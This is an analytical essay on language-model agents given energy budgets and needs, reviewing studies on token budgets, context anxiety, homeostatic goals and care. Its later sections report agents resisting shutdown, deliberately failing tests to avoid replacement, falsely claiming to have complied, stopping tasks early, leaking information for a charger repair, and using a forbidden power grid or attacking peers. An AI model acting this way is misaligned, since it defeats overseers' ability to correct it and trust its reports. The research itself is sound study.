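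## Language-model agents given batteries and energy budgets

A program without a body can still have an energy budget that shrinks as it works. This is easy to try with language-model agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out actions. They reason in tokens, so an experimenter can deduct energy for each token, increase the deduction, and see whether the agent writes fewer of them.

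### An economy where thinking uses energy

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put five small language models into a simulated economy. Every token an agent generates uses up some of its energy:

energy used = *k* × *T* × *S*^α

*T* is the number of tokens, *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *k* is 0.015, and α sets how much more energy a larger model uses per token. With α at 0.5, a model with 4 billion parameters uses 0.03 units of energy per token, and one with 9 billion uses 0.045. An agent shuts down when its energy reaches zero, and it can restart only if another agent gives it energy.

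Each run lasts up to 30 rounds. In every round, each agent first recommends an action for every agent, including itself. It then chooses to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle, which uses 10 units of energy. The jobs are multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, and agents that solve the same one split the reward. Each agent's prompt includes the energy it uses per token and what happened in its last ten rounds, along with instructions to stay active and to maximise either its own energy or the group's total.

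In the competitive version, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in each of five runs. The two largest shut down in every run. On average, the model of size 8 lasted 14 rounds and the model of size 9 lasted about 5. They had earned only 55% and 38% of the energy they spent, respectively.

The cooperative version kept the same energy rules but changed the goal, which was one sentence in the prompt. This change strongly affected how the agents responded to another agent's empty battery. No agent had donated anything in the competitive runs, but in the cooperative runs one of the small models spent 29% of its turns donating. Nearly all the donations went to the two largest models, which lasted longer as a result. No agent earned as much as it spent. The donor shut down in two of the five runs, and another small model shut down in one.

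### Did a higher price shorten the thinking?

Hansen and colleagues also ran the economy with α at zero, so every model used 0.015 units of energy per token. No agent shut down. They report the energy each agent used per round, and dividing that by 0.015 gives a rough token count. The next table gives these counts for the competitive runs. It omits the cooperative runs because their energy figures may include donations.

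| Agent | Size | Higher price | Tokens per round at higher price | Tokens per round at 0.015 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.030 | 4,230 | 4,370 | −3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.030 | 3,470 | 3,660 | −5% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.030 | 4,670 | 4,730 | −1% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.042 | 7,780 | 7,650 | +2% |
| 5 | 9 | 0.045 | 10,020 | 10,220 | −2% |

Agent 5 used about 10,000 tokens a round under both thinking penalties, although one was three times the other. For comparison, tripling the parcel robot's penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 points a second would cut its thinking time from 15 seconds to 9.5.

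The agents' earnings support the same conclusion. If an agent doesn't change its behavior when that behavior uses half as much energy, it should earn twice as much per unit of energy. The three small agents came close to this. Agent 1, for example, went from earning 1.39 units per unit of energy to 2.67. The choice of jobs also hardly changed, with hard jobs making up 38% of attempts in both conditions.

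The higher energy rate may have affected whether the large agents worked at all. Agents 4 and 5 stayed idle in 10% and 14% of their turns at the higher rate, and never at the lower one. But an agent uses energy on its recommendations and its decision before it goes idle, so by then it has already used much of what it might have saved.

Agent 5's results make it unlikely that 10,000 tokens of thought were worth the energy at both the lower and higher rates per token. At the higher rate, it used about 451 units a round, so it lost energy on an easy job even when it gave the right answer. To break even, it would have had to finish the whole round in about 4,400 tokens. Yet 47% of the jobs it attempted across all the competitive experiments were easy.

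The estimate has several weaknesses. Agent 5's energy use varied by about 18% from run to run, which could hide a modest reduction but not a halving. At the higher energy charge per token, it lasted only about five rounds, so its average there covers only the start of the runs. Its energy use also includes the energy deducted for staying idle, but this is equivalent to only about 30 tokens a round. More importantly, the experimenters used small models and told them about the charge but did not train them to respond to it. Larger or specially trained models might respond differently.

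### Giving the agents less to think about

Two other changes to the economy reduced thinking much more than the price did. When Hansen and colleagues removed the stage in which agents advise each other, agent 5 used half as many tokens, about 4,900 a round. It then lasted almost 16 rounds on average in the competitive version, and agent 4 shut down in only one run out of five.

Without the advice, agents chose the same job as each other much more often. But four of the five agents earned more per unit of energy without it, so on balance the advice was not worth the energy it used. A metareasoning agent would have noticed this and kept its advice very short, but these agents generated thousands of tokens at the advice stage, which they could not skip.

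The other change cut the list of jobs from twelve to six. Hansen and colleagues expected the agents to struggle, but the three small agents still earned more than they spent in the competitive version. On average, the agents spent less energy on deciding what to do. The largest reported drop was for agent 3 in the cooperative version, from about 2,460 tokens a round to 1,400. With only five runs, this could partly be chance.

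According to Evans's search hypothesis, emotion shortens the list of options an agent considers, but here the experimenters shortened it. The token counts contain no evidence that the agents' own shortage of energy made them consider fewer jobs.

### Training under a budget

Training can make an agent's choice of its next step depend on how much of its budget that step would use. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, which were also agents 3 and 5 in the Energy Society. The agents mostly carried out requests by writing code to operate simulated apps, such as music and payment apps. Each agent had a limited number of turns, app calls or tokens, and after every turn it received a message showing how much was left.

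Without further training, the message helped little. Even with 36 turns, the larger model finished only 37% of the tasks within its budget, and the smaller one 19%. When the budget was set in tokens, the larger model exceeded it more than half the time.

Lamb and colleagues then trained the models by trial and error, with rewards that depended on the budget. They did not discount later rewards, so only the budget gave the models a reason to finish early. Both models became much better at finishing tasks within budget, including budgets not used in training. They also began to use more tokens when the budget was larger or the task was harder. Models rewarded only for success received the same messages but used about the same number of tokens whatever the budget was.

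Some of the saving came from better planning. The trained models made about 1.9 app calls per turn with a limit of 10 turns, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a limit of 32. In a separate test in a simulated grid of rooms, the larger model had seven turns to open two doors. It calculated that the route should take five turns, sent seven moves in a single turn, and finished in four turns.

The rewards they compared resemble several ideas about need discussed earlier. Deducting reward for every step works like a penalty on time or a steadily growing deficit. Withholding the reward from any agent that exceeds its budget works like a viability limit, which has no effect until the agent crosses it. The table shows how far each rule fell short, on average, of the best rule at each budget.

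| Training rule | Average shortfall in tasks finished within budget |
|---|---|
| Fixed and growing penalties for overspending | 2.9 points |
| No reward after overspending | 3.3 points |
| A charge that grows from the first step | 3.8 points |
| A penalty of 1 for any overspending | 6.0 points |
| Stop the attempt at the limit | 7.6 points |

Pressure from the first step therefore had no clear advantage over a limit. Agents given the flat penalty of 1 stayed within budget most reliably but solved fewer tasks, possibly because they became too cautious near the limit.

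The rule in the last row comes closest to giving an agent a mortal body, because the attempt ends when the budget runs out. It did worse than letting the agent continue without reward. Lamb and colleagues explain that an agent that continues past the limit produces more behaviour for training to discourage. However, most of these comparisons rest on one training run per rule, and repeated runs of one rule differed by around ten points at some budgets.

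This is better evidence than the Energy Society that a falling resource can shorten thinking, but it applies only to short thinking, because the larger model could use at most 768 tokens to reason during training. The trained agents still sometimes overspent, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget also needs an outside cutoff.

### Estimating how much is left to do

An agent also needs some idea of how much more work a task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading models of early 2026 could estimate this for box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and warehouse management. Each model first worked without a limit. The researchers then replayed the record to it one turn at a time, asking at each turn how much more it would need to finish, or whether finishing was impossible.

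Every model underestimated the remaining amount more often than it overestimated it, on every kind of task. When an attempt was going to fail, the models usually predicted failure only in the last fifth of the budget. After 60% of the budget was used, they still rated more than 70% of these attempts as feasible.

Models that performed better on tasks did not reliably make better estimates. On the searches, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more accurately predicted how much it would use.

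Even these poor estimates would have been useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping whenever a model declared its task impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts. The success rate would fall by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned attempts would have worked.

An agent with a battery gauge can know exactly how much energy it has left and still be wrong about how much it needs.

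### Rushing as the context runs out

Some language models have the opposite problem and stop too soon. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task gradually fills it. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), about the company's coding agent, reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to be near the end of its window, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated the remaining space, giving very precise but wrong figures.

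Engineers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term does not imply that the model feels anything. Cognition had to put reminders at the beginning and end of the prompt to stop the model from finishing early. Its engineers got better results by switching on a window of a million tokens but letting the agent use only 200,000 of them. The model then behaved normally, although its real limit had not grown.

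That is a practical version of the case in which a technician feeds the battery robot false readings. Behaviour followed the apparent amount left rather than the real amount, as the functionalist view would predict.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports the same early finishes in Sonnet 4.5. Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space was not enough to stop them, so Anthropic had to clear the context window completely and give the task to a fresh agent with notes on the work so far.

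*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of the problem. It tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. The models sometimes gave up, writing that the solution would be too long, even though all the puzzles fitted within their limits. Giving up accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

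When a model expressed this worry, its accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower, even after the researchers allowed for differences between models and numbers of disks. Its correct answers were also 54% longer. The worry was therefore associated with both stopping too early and writing too much, but it may not have caused either. A model that is already struggling with a puzzle might be more likely to mention its limits.

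A further experiment suggests that the worry itself does some harm. Igbinedion and colleagues trained another model only on correct solutions without such remarks, all from puzzles with even numbers of disks. On five-disk puzzles, which were not in this training, the share of answers showing the worry fell from 28% to 12%, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Training on all correct solutions, including worried ones, lowered accuracy to 47%. Each figure comes from only 30 puzzles, so the rise to 83% is just two more correct answers and could be chance, but the fall to 47% is much less likely to be.

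Newer models still tend to save space early. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) measured how full the context window was when models first chose to shorten their own record of a task. When a Kimi model was told to consider shortening at 85%, it typically waited until about 84% of a 128,000-token budget was in use. Without that instruction, it typically began at 29%, and a Claude Opus model at 16%. Shortening early can be useful because a shorter record means less text to process at each step. In one test, Kimi processed 41% fewer tokens overall when it managed its own record. But a model that shortens its record too early may discard something it needs later.

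According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, several recent Claude models can see a countdown of the tokens left for a whole task, which is meant to help them prioritize and finish gracefully. Whether a countdown helps presumably depends on how a model has learned to respond to it. The budget-trained agents used theirs to plan, while Sonnet 4.5 cut work short because of a limit it had not reached.

### A robot that could not recharge

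In the best-known case of a language model with a real battery, the model produced more text as its attempts to recharge failed. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real workplaces, reported the case in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). Language models operated a small wheeled robot in an office, with tasks such as finding a package and delivering butter. The model chose actions like driving, taking a photo or returning to the charging dock, and the robot's own software carried them out.

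The scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best model of October 2025 completed 40% of the tasks, while people using the same controls completed 95%. Sharrock and colleagues explain that in more advanced robots, companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind use a language model to plan and a second model to turn its plans into movements of joints and grippers. Andon Labs chose a robot simple enough to need no second model, so that the test measured only the language model.

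The incident happened while Andon Labs was developing its test. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was in control, the battery was low, and the charging dock seemed faulty. The software kept sending the same instruction to return to the dock and work on the task step by step. At first the model responded sensibly. It tried to dock, reported that the battery was at 19% and not charging, and recommended that a person check the dock. When the instruction came again, it tried again and failed.

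After about twenty attempts, the model was producing pages of mock crash reports, one of which included the line "To dock or not to dock?" It then wrote notes from a therapy session for the robot, followed by a musical about docking.

Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure, but wrote nothing comparable. The original incident happened once, with an old model under a repeated prompt, so we can infer little from it about how robots usually behave when their batteries run low.

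A growing need is also an unlikely cause of the text. The model reported the same battery level, voltage and current after its second attempt as after more than twenty. It may have stopped checking the gauge and copied the old figures, but either way, the deficit it reported stayed the same while its replies became stranger. The repeated instruction and the growing record of failures are more likely causes, because a language model's earlier replies become part of the text it continues from.

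Still, the incident exposes a gap in the argument that need ends deliberation, because a need that the agent can't satisfy could prolong it. The parcel robot's hunger shortens its thinking only because acting sooner gets it recharged sooner. If the dock is broken, the battery keeps draining whether the robot thinks or drives, so the drain is no longer a reason to stop thinking. A new idea for recharging also becomes more valuable as the battery empties, which gives the robot more reason to keep looking for one.

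The need to recharge could also let other people manipulate the agent. Prompted by the incident, Sharrock and colleagues made models believe that their battery was low and the charger broken, then asked them to reveal confidential information in exchange for a repair. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, though it may not have understood that the contents were confidential. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. We can't tell whether the low charge made any difference without a comparison in which a robot with a full battery gets the same requests.

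A robot with a broken dock needs a way to give up. It could declare the task impossible, as the models in *BAGEN* could, then call for help and keep still to save power. If the model doesn't do this, software outside it can. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap for Claude agents that run unattended. Without a cap, such an agent might retry a failing test all night. When an agent reaches the cap, its session goes idle with its files and conversation intact, and it can continue once someone raises the cap.

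## Arguments for and against building agents with needs of their own

A need can influence more than how long an agent thinks. It may limit how much of anything the agent tries to get, and it may give the agent a reason to help others or to resist being switched off. A designer who only wants a robot to stop deliberating would have to accept these side effects.

### Goals with a target range

Many warnings about advanced AI concern a machine that maximises something. In the standard example, an AI system scores a point for every paperclip it makes, so it never has a reason to stop and eventually uses up resources that people need. Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that homeostatic goals avoid this problem because they have a target range. An animal needs enough food, but eating far too much is bad for it, even apart from its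 other needs.

Suppose one machine earns a point per paperclip. Another has a set point of 100 paperclips and loses points equal to the square of the difference between its paperclip count and 100. The table shows how many points each machine gains by making one more paperclip.

| Paperclips so far | Gain without a limit | Gain with a set point of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |
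| 100 | 1 | −1 |
| 110 | 1 | −21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about −2 million |

Squared losses also stop an agent from neglecting one goal for another. Suppose it needs 10 units of food and 10 of water. If it added up its supplies, 20 units of food and no water would be as good as 10 of each. With squared losses, the lopsided supply scores −200 and the balanced one scores 0.

Pihlakas expects such an agent to rest once it has enough of everything, and to accept new targets more easily than a maximiser would. Safety rules need a limit too, or an AI system might spend unlimited resources checking that it was completely safe. That would repeat R1D1's mistake on a much larger scale.

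A reader of the essay objected that a target doesn't remove the reason to keep checking. An AI system designed to put exactly 100 paperclips in a bin can never be certain that they are there. Suppose the count has a 10% chance of being off by one, and each recount halves that chance. The first recount raises the expected score by 0.05 points, the second by 0.025 and the third by 0.0125, and the gain never reaches zero. Deducting 0.01 points per recount would stop the system after three, but that penalizes time spent and has nothing to do with the target.

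The reader also imagined a "lazy" AI system that finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. With little effort, it might make a copy of itself without the laziness and leave the copy to guard the bin. Pihlakas replied that making the copy would take some effort, that the system should be responsible for what its copy does, and that an agent should have many goals, which a copy fanatically guarding the bin would disrupt. Pihlakas also said that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the agent's other goals to restrain it.

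Bounded goals can also add up over time, as Pihlakas acknowledges. The battery robot needs a charge of only 90, but it will need that charge again tomorrow and next year. If each charger has a 10% chance of failing within a year, independently of the others, a second charger cuts the chance of having no working charger from 10% to 1%, and a third cuts it to 0.1%. A robot with a bounded need could therefore have a reason to collect chargers.

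### Language models and target ranges

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep a quantity within a target range described in a prompt. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and gave each ten trials of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model saw how far a quantity was from its target and chose how much to consume. It then received a text reward that was lower if it had consumed too much or too little. Random changes also moved the quantity up or down.

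Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. With two, they often consumed one far beyond its target and neglected the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions. At step 99 it consumed another 325 units, when it already had 10,657 too many.

The models usually behaved well at first. In another trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then started overconsuming one and finished 227 units above its target. The two quantities didn't affect each other, so the task required no difficult compromise, and the context window was far from full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models copied their own recent actions, much as reasoning models get stuck in loops. They also suggest that training may have taught the models to maximise by default,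 but they tested neither explanation.

These results show that a designer can't make a language model behave moderately just by describing a set point in its prompt. They are weaker evidence of how often current models would fail this way, because both models are old and Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected failures without overall scores. Some trials went well to the end. Nobody had trained these models to regulate anything, so the results don't show whether such training would work.

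### From mortality to care

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, by Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025), makes a more ambitious claim for needs, arguing that vulnerable, mortal agents can come to care for others.

One argument for giving agents needs of their own is that an agent with a body is part of the world, so the world can damage its sensors, its motors and even the program that chooses its actions. Unless the agent makes an effort, it drifts towards a state from which it can't recover, and in this sense it is mortal. Most simulated agents are not, because they start again after they fail. A mortal agent needs a homeostatic drive to keep it away from such states.

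Since the agent can't foresee every danger, Christov-Moore and colleagues think it should keep as many options open as possible. They call this maximising **empowerment**, an agent's control over the variety of future states. In a simple world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about in a given time. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3. If a damaged wheel limits it to two rooms, its empowerment falls to 1, and with a flat battery it is 0. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids death without needing a separate rule for it.

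Other agents can increase or reduce these options. Suppose a second robot can open locked doors, which lets the first reach 16 rooms and raises its empowerment to 4. The first robot then has a reason to repair the second if it breaks down. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that a vulnerable agent never fully controls its own body, so it has no sharp boundary between itself and a reliable partner. It may treat the partner as part of itself and therefore look after it.

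The argument could fail where it moves from self-interest to helping. If the first robot could take the second robot's battery and use the extra range to reach 32 rooms, its empowerment would rise to 5, so robbing its partner would be better than repairing it. Christov-Moore and colleagues limit their claim to "sufficiently interdependent" settings. They reply that an agent which restricts others for a quick gain usually loses more later, because it shares its vulnerability with them and needs their help.

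That may be true of equals who meet repeatedly. But eldercare is among the first examples Christov-Moore and colleagues give, and a frail patient may have nothing that a robot needs. The robot could still care for the patient if it treated the patient as part of itself, but if reliability determines what belongs to the self, a charger is a better candidate than a patient.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put language models in a situation where cooperation would have saved them. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, each losing one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give each other power or tap a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. In the scarcest version, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the shared battery.

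Across the 11 models tested, agents almost never gave each other power. Scarcity substantially increased use of the forbidden grid in nearly half of the models, though a few, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, hardly ever used it. Only half of the agents that behaved ethically survived, although cooperation could have saved them all. These models learned from text, not from living in danger, so the result doesn't refute a theory about agents that learn while mortal. But it shows that telling agents they share a danger isn't enough to make them help each other.

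### What made simulated agents help

Kingson Man and Damasio proposed vulnerable soft robots in 2019, and Man has since tested when agents with needs of their own help each other. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) based their first simulation on monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent has all the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can't do anything for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent's energy is low for ten steps in a row.

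Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food. One ignored its partner, and another could see its partner's energy. A third could not see it, but the partner's drive counted towards its own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The fourth version had both the information about its partner's hunger and the shared drive. In 20 training runs of each version, only the two with the shared drive learned to keep both agents alive for long. The agent that could see its partner's hunger but lacked the shared drive let the partner starve. The agent with the shared drive but no information passed far more food than its partner needed, while the agent with both passed food mainly when its partner was hungry.

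The coupling works because passing food to a hungry partner lowers the shared drive more than eating it does. In this simulation, an agent's drive is about 2.94 points higher when its energy is low than when it is high. If the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy, passing the food lowers the shared drive by 1.47, because the partner's drive has a weight of 0.5. Eating would only remove a 10% chance of a 2.94-point rise, which is worth 0.29. Looking one step ahead, the agent should therefore pass the food. Its care for its partner comes from the weight, which the experimenters chose. If the weight were below 0.1, the agent should eat and leave its partner hungry.

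Christov-Moore and colleagues describe this finding as highly relevant to their account of care. It supports the idea that shared needs produce helping. It neither supports nor fairly tests the idea that mortality produces shared needs. The agent with the food did depend on its partner, because the run ended if the partner starved. But the agent earned reward only when its drive fell. If it ate at every step, its drive stayed the same and it earned nothing, so it lost no reward when the run ended.

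Another simulation came closer to a fair test. Two agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each might need the other's help later, but again, only agents with a shared drive learned to help. However, each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so its chance of having one in the next 100 steps was about 5%. The learning method also multiplied rewards by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counted for 37% of its value. Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument concerns agents that plan much further ahead.

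Yoshida and Man also made the agent work out its partner's energy from outward signs, a little like facial expressions. It learned how its energy affected its own expressions, then applied this to its partner. With a shared drive as well, the pair lasted about 2,800 steps in one simulation, compared with about 340 when the agent only observed its partner. This method worked because both agents expressed their energy in the same way, which a robot and an elderly patient would not necessarily do.

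### Survival as a means and as an end

An agent doesn't need a body to have a reason to survive. A robot that is switched off can't deliver parcels, so the goal of delivering parcels gives it a reason to stay on. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have tendencies like this "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives, but he did not mean numbers that measure needs. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that, on this account, survival is useful for reaching other goals and need not be desirable in itself.

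A parcel robot that stays on only to make deliveries has no reason to stay on once the last parcel has arrived or another robot has taken over the round. A robot with a need for energy would still have a deficit to reduce. If its designer also taught it to treat a flat battery as the worst possible state, it would have a reason to resist being switched off whether or not anyone needed its work.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measured how often current agents protect themselves. In each test, a simulated person asked an agent with software tools to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. Across 6,944 tests on 15 models, the agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change 26.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When agents resisted, the person did not get the outcome they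 needed in 70% of cases.

Some of this behaviour protected the task. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of tests, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Other behaviour seemed to protect the agent. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of cases when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, but in 5% when it would not.

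These comparisons help with a problem in earlier work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concluded from two older studies that researchers couldn't yet tell whether agents were preserving themselves as a means to another goal or reacting in some simpler way to how a scenario was written. Zhang and colleagues kept the decision the same and changed who stood to lose from it, but they warn that this does not reveal an agent's actual motives.

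The agents in these tests sometimes resisted shutdown even though they had no energy needs, and adding such needs would give them another reason to resist. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. They offer no test of either claim.

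They also expect mortal agents to be usefully cautious, avoiding actions that nobody can undo. But they treat an agent's own death as infinitely irreversible, so the same caution would lead the agent to avoid permanent shutdown most of all.

### Attacks and abandoned tasks

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language-model agents an energy supply. They based their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gained 50 from food, and died when its energy ran out. It could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

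In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, a single agent had 20 steps to fetch treasure from the north. The route was either safe or blocked by poison that the agent had to cross, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent. The table shows how often each model attacked its neighbour in the first experiment and how often it followed the instruction to fetch the treasure in the second.

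| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for treasure, safe path | Went for treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
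| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The percentages are consistent with just six trials per model in each condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six. Its attacks fell to one in six when the prompt included a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

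Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models survival habits. The agents' attacks fit that explanation, but the prompt described killing as a way to get energy and gave the agents no other task. Comparing them with agents that could attack but did not need energy would show how much the need contributed to the attacks.

Refusing to cross the poison is even weaker evidence of a survival instinct. The models that always tried to cross got only about half as far north as they did on the safe path, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had little reason to enter the poison.

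The poison experiment also gives a reason to doubt that a threat to survival makes an agent decisive. Masumori and Ikegami counted the steps near the edge of the poison that took the agent no further north, including sideways moves. GPT-4o averaged 11 such steps out of 20, compared with none on the safe path. The danger gave the agent a reason not to go north while it was still under instruction to go there, and it hesitated.

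*Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that an agent managing a company's financial data did its tasks perfectly in normal conditions but misbehaved when its survival was threatened.

### Who controls the charger

An agent that needs energy gives leverage to whoever controls its supply. If the agent's drive is the square of its energy shortfall, a charge of 5 points is worth 25 to a battery-powered robot that is 5 points short and 75 to one that is 10 points short. If delivering a parcel is worth 10 points, the robot with the larger shortfall should abandon up to seven parcels to get the charge. Someone who wanted to misuse the robot could therefore keep its battery low before offering it a charge.

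Andon Labs tried a similar bargain when it offered models a repaired charger in exchange for confidential information. A robot that valued only its deliveries would also have some reason to accept, since it can't deliver anything with a flat battery. But it would have no reason to give up seven deliveries for a charge that let it make only two.

Leverage can also help the rightful owner. Masumori and Ikegami suggest, but did not test, that agents could depend on society for resources, so that those which respected its values would get more support and last longer. This would also reward agents that only appeared to respect those values, so it would work only as well as society could detect pretence. In 43% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues found, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it had not taken the step it promised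 or claimed to have taken.

### Could such an agent suffer?

Needs might also be bad for the agent. Hunger and pain influence animals partly by being unpleasant, and Man and Damasio wanted their vulnerable robots to have feelings or something equivalent. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger fears that conscious machines would bring suffering on a huge scale, and in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on any research that is meant to make machines conscious, or that researchers know might do so.

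*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that a designer could build a machine with the function of pain but not the suffering. If that doubt is right, a need strong enough to do what pain does could be a moral problem, because it could also make the machine suffer. A robot with a broken charger would then be worst off, since its need would keep growing and the robot could do nothing about it.

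*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument, as he states it, is unsound because it rests on a category error. A simpler reply is that most of the agents discussed so far, such as those that lose a tenth of a point for each second of thought, give us no more reason to suspect suffering than a thermostat does. A thermostat regulates temperature, but few people think that a cold room hurts it.

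How far that reply extends depends on what makes something a need. A functionalist would begin to worry about programs whose numbers play much more of the role hunger plays in an animal than the battery robot's single number does. An enactivist would begin to worry about machines that really maintain themselves. The two views disagree about which machines might suffer, but on both, the risk rises as a designer makes the needs more like an animal's. Someone who only wants a planner to stop on time can avoid that risk by using a clock.

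### Needs that never threaten existence

Some designs try to keep the benefits of need without making the agent mortal. One would replace hunger with tiredness. Suppose the parcel robot's tiredness grows while it thinks, at the same rate as its hunger did, and disappears when it rests. The robot then thinks for the same length of time before stopping as it did with hunger. Nothing irreversible happens if it gets very tired, so it has less reason to protect its own existence.

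Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest several needs of this kind as ways to make a simulated agent vulnerable, including fatigue that temporarily disrupts its choices and heat that slows its processor. They report no test of whether these needs are safer. Slowing the processor could also prolong deliberation, because the same calculation would take longer.

The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who changed the threat in some scenarios from permanent deletion to a restricted mode. The share of tests in which an agent's self-preservation blocked the required outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Cases in which agents mentioned their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all tests, but cases in which they mentioned the task stayed at 12%. Blocking fell by 39 percentage points in Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly changed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A harmless need therefore seems likely to reduce one kind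 of resistance in some models, but not the kind Omohundro described.

Results from the budget-trained language models also suggest that an agent can learn from a limit that doesn't end its existence. Withholding the reward when the agent exceeded its budget worked better than stopping it at the limit.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested another kind of harmless internal state. They gave each agent a "guilt" variable that rose when it used the forbidden grid and a "satisfaction" variable that rose when it shared power or joined other agents at a meeting place. Once either variable was high enough, the program described it to the agent in words. This reduced use of the grid by up to 54% and raised cooperation by more than 1,000%, though cooperation started from almost nothing. The agents still died if their power ran out, so the experiment shows that a harmless state can partly restrain a dangerous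 need, but not that it could replace one.

### A satisfied state that includes being switched off

A designer could also try to make the agent content to be switched off, but it is hard to choose what score to give that state. Suppose the battery robot tries to minimize its total drive over the next hour. Its drive averages 4 per minute while it works, so an hour of work totals 240. The next table compares that with an hour switched off.

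| Drive counted for each minute off | Total for an hour off | What the robot has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as at its set point | 0 | Get itself switched off |
| 4, as in normal work | 240 | Neither seek nor resist being off |
| 6,400, as at its viability limit | 384,000 | Resist at almost any price |

Giving the off state a score of zero makes it as good as being fully charged, and so better than an ordinary working hour. The robot might then switch itself off, or behave badly enough that somebody else does it. A score of 4 makes the robot indifferent between working and being off, but only while its average score at work stays at 4. If a charger breaks and the average rises to 9, being off becomes attractive again, so the designer would have to keep adjusting the score for being off.

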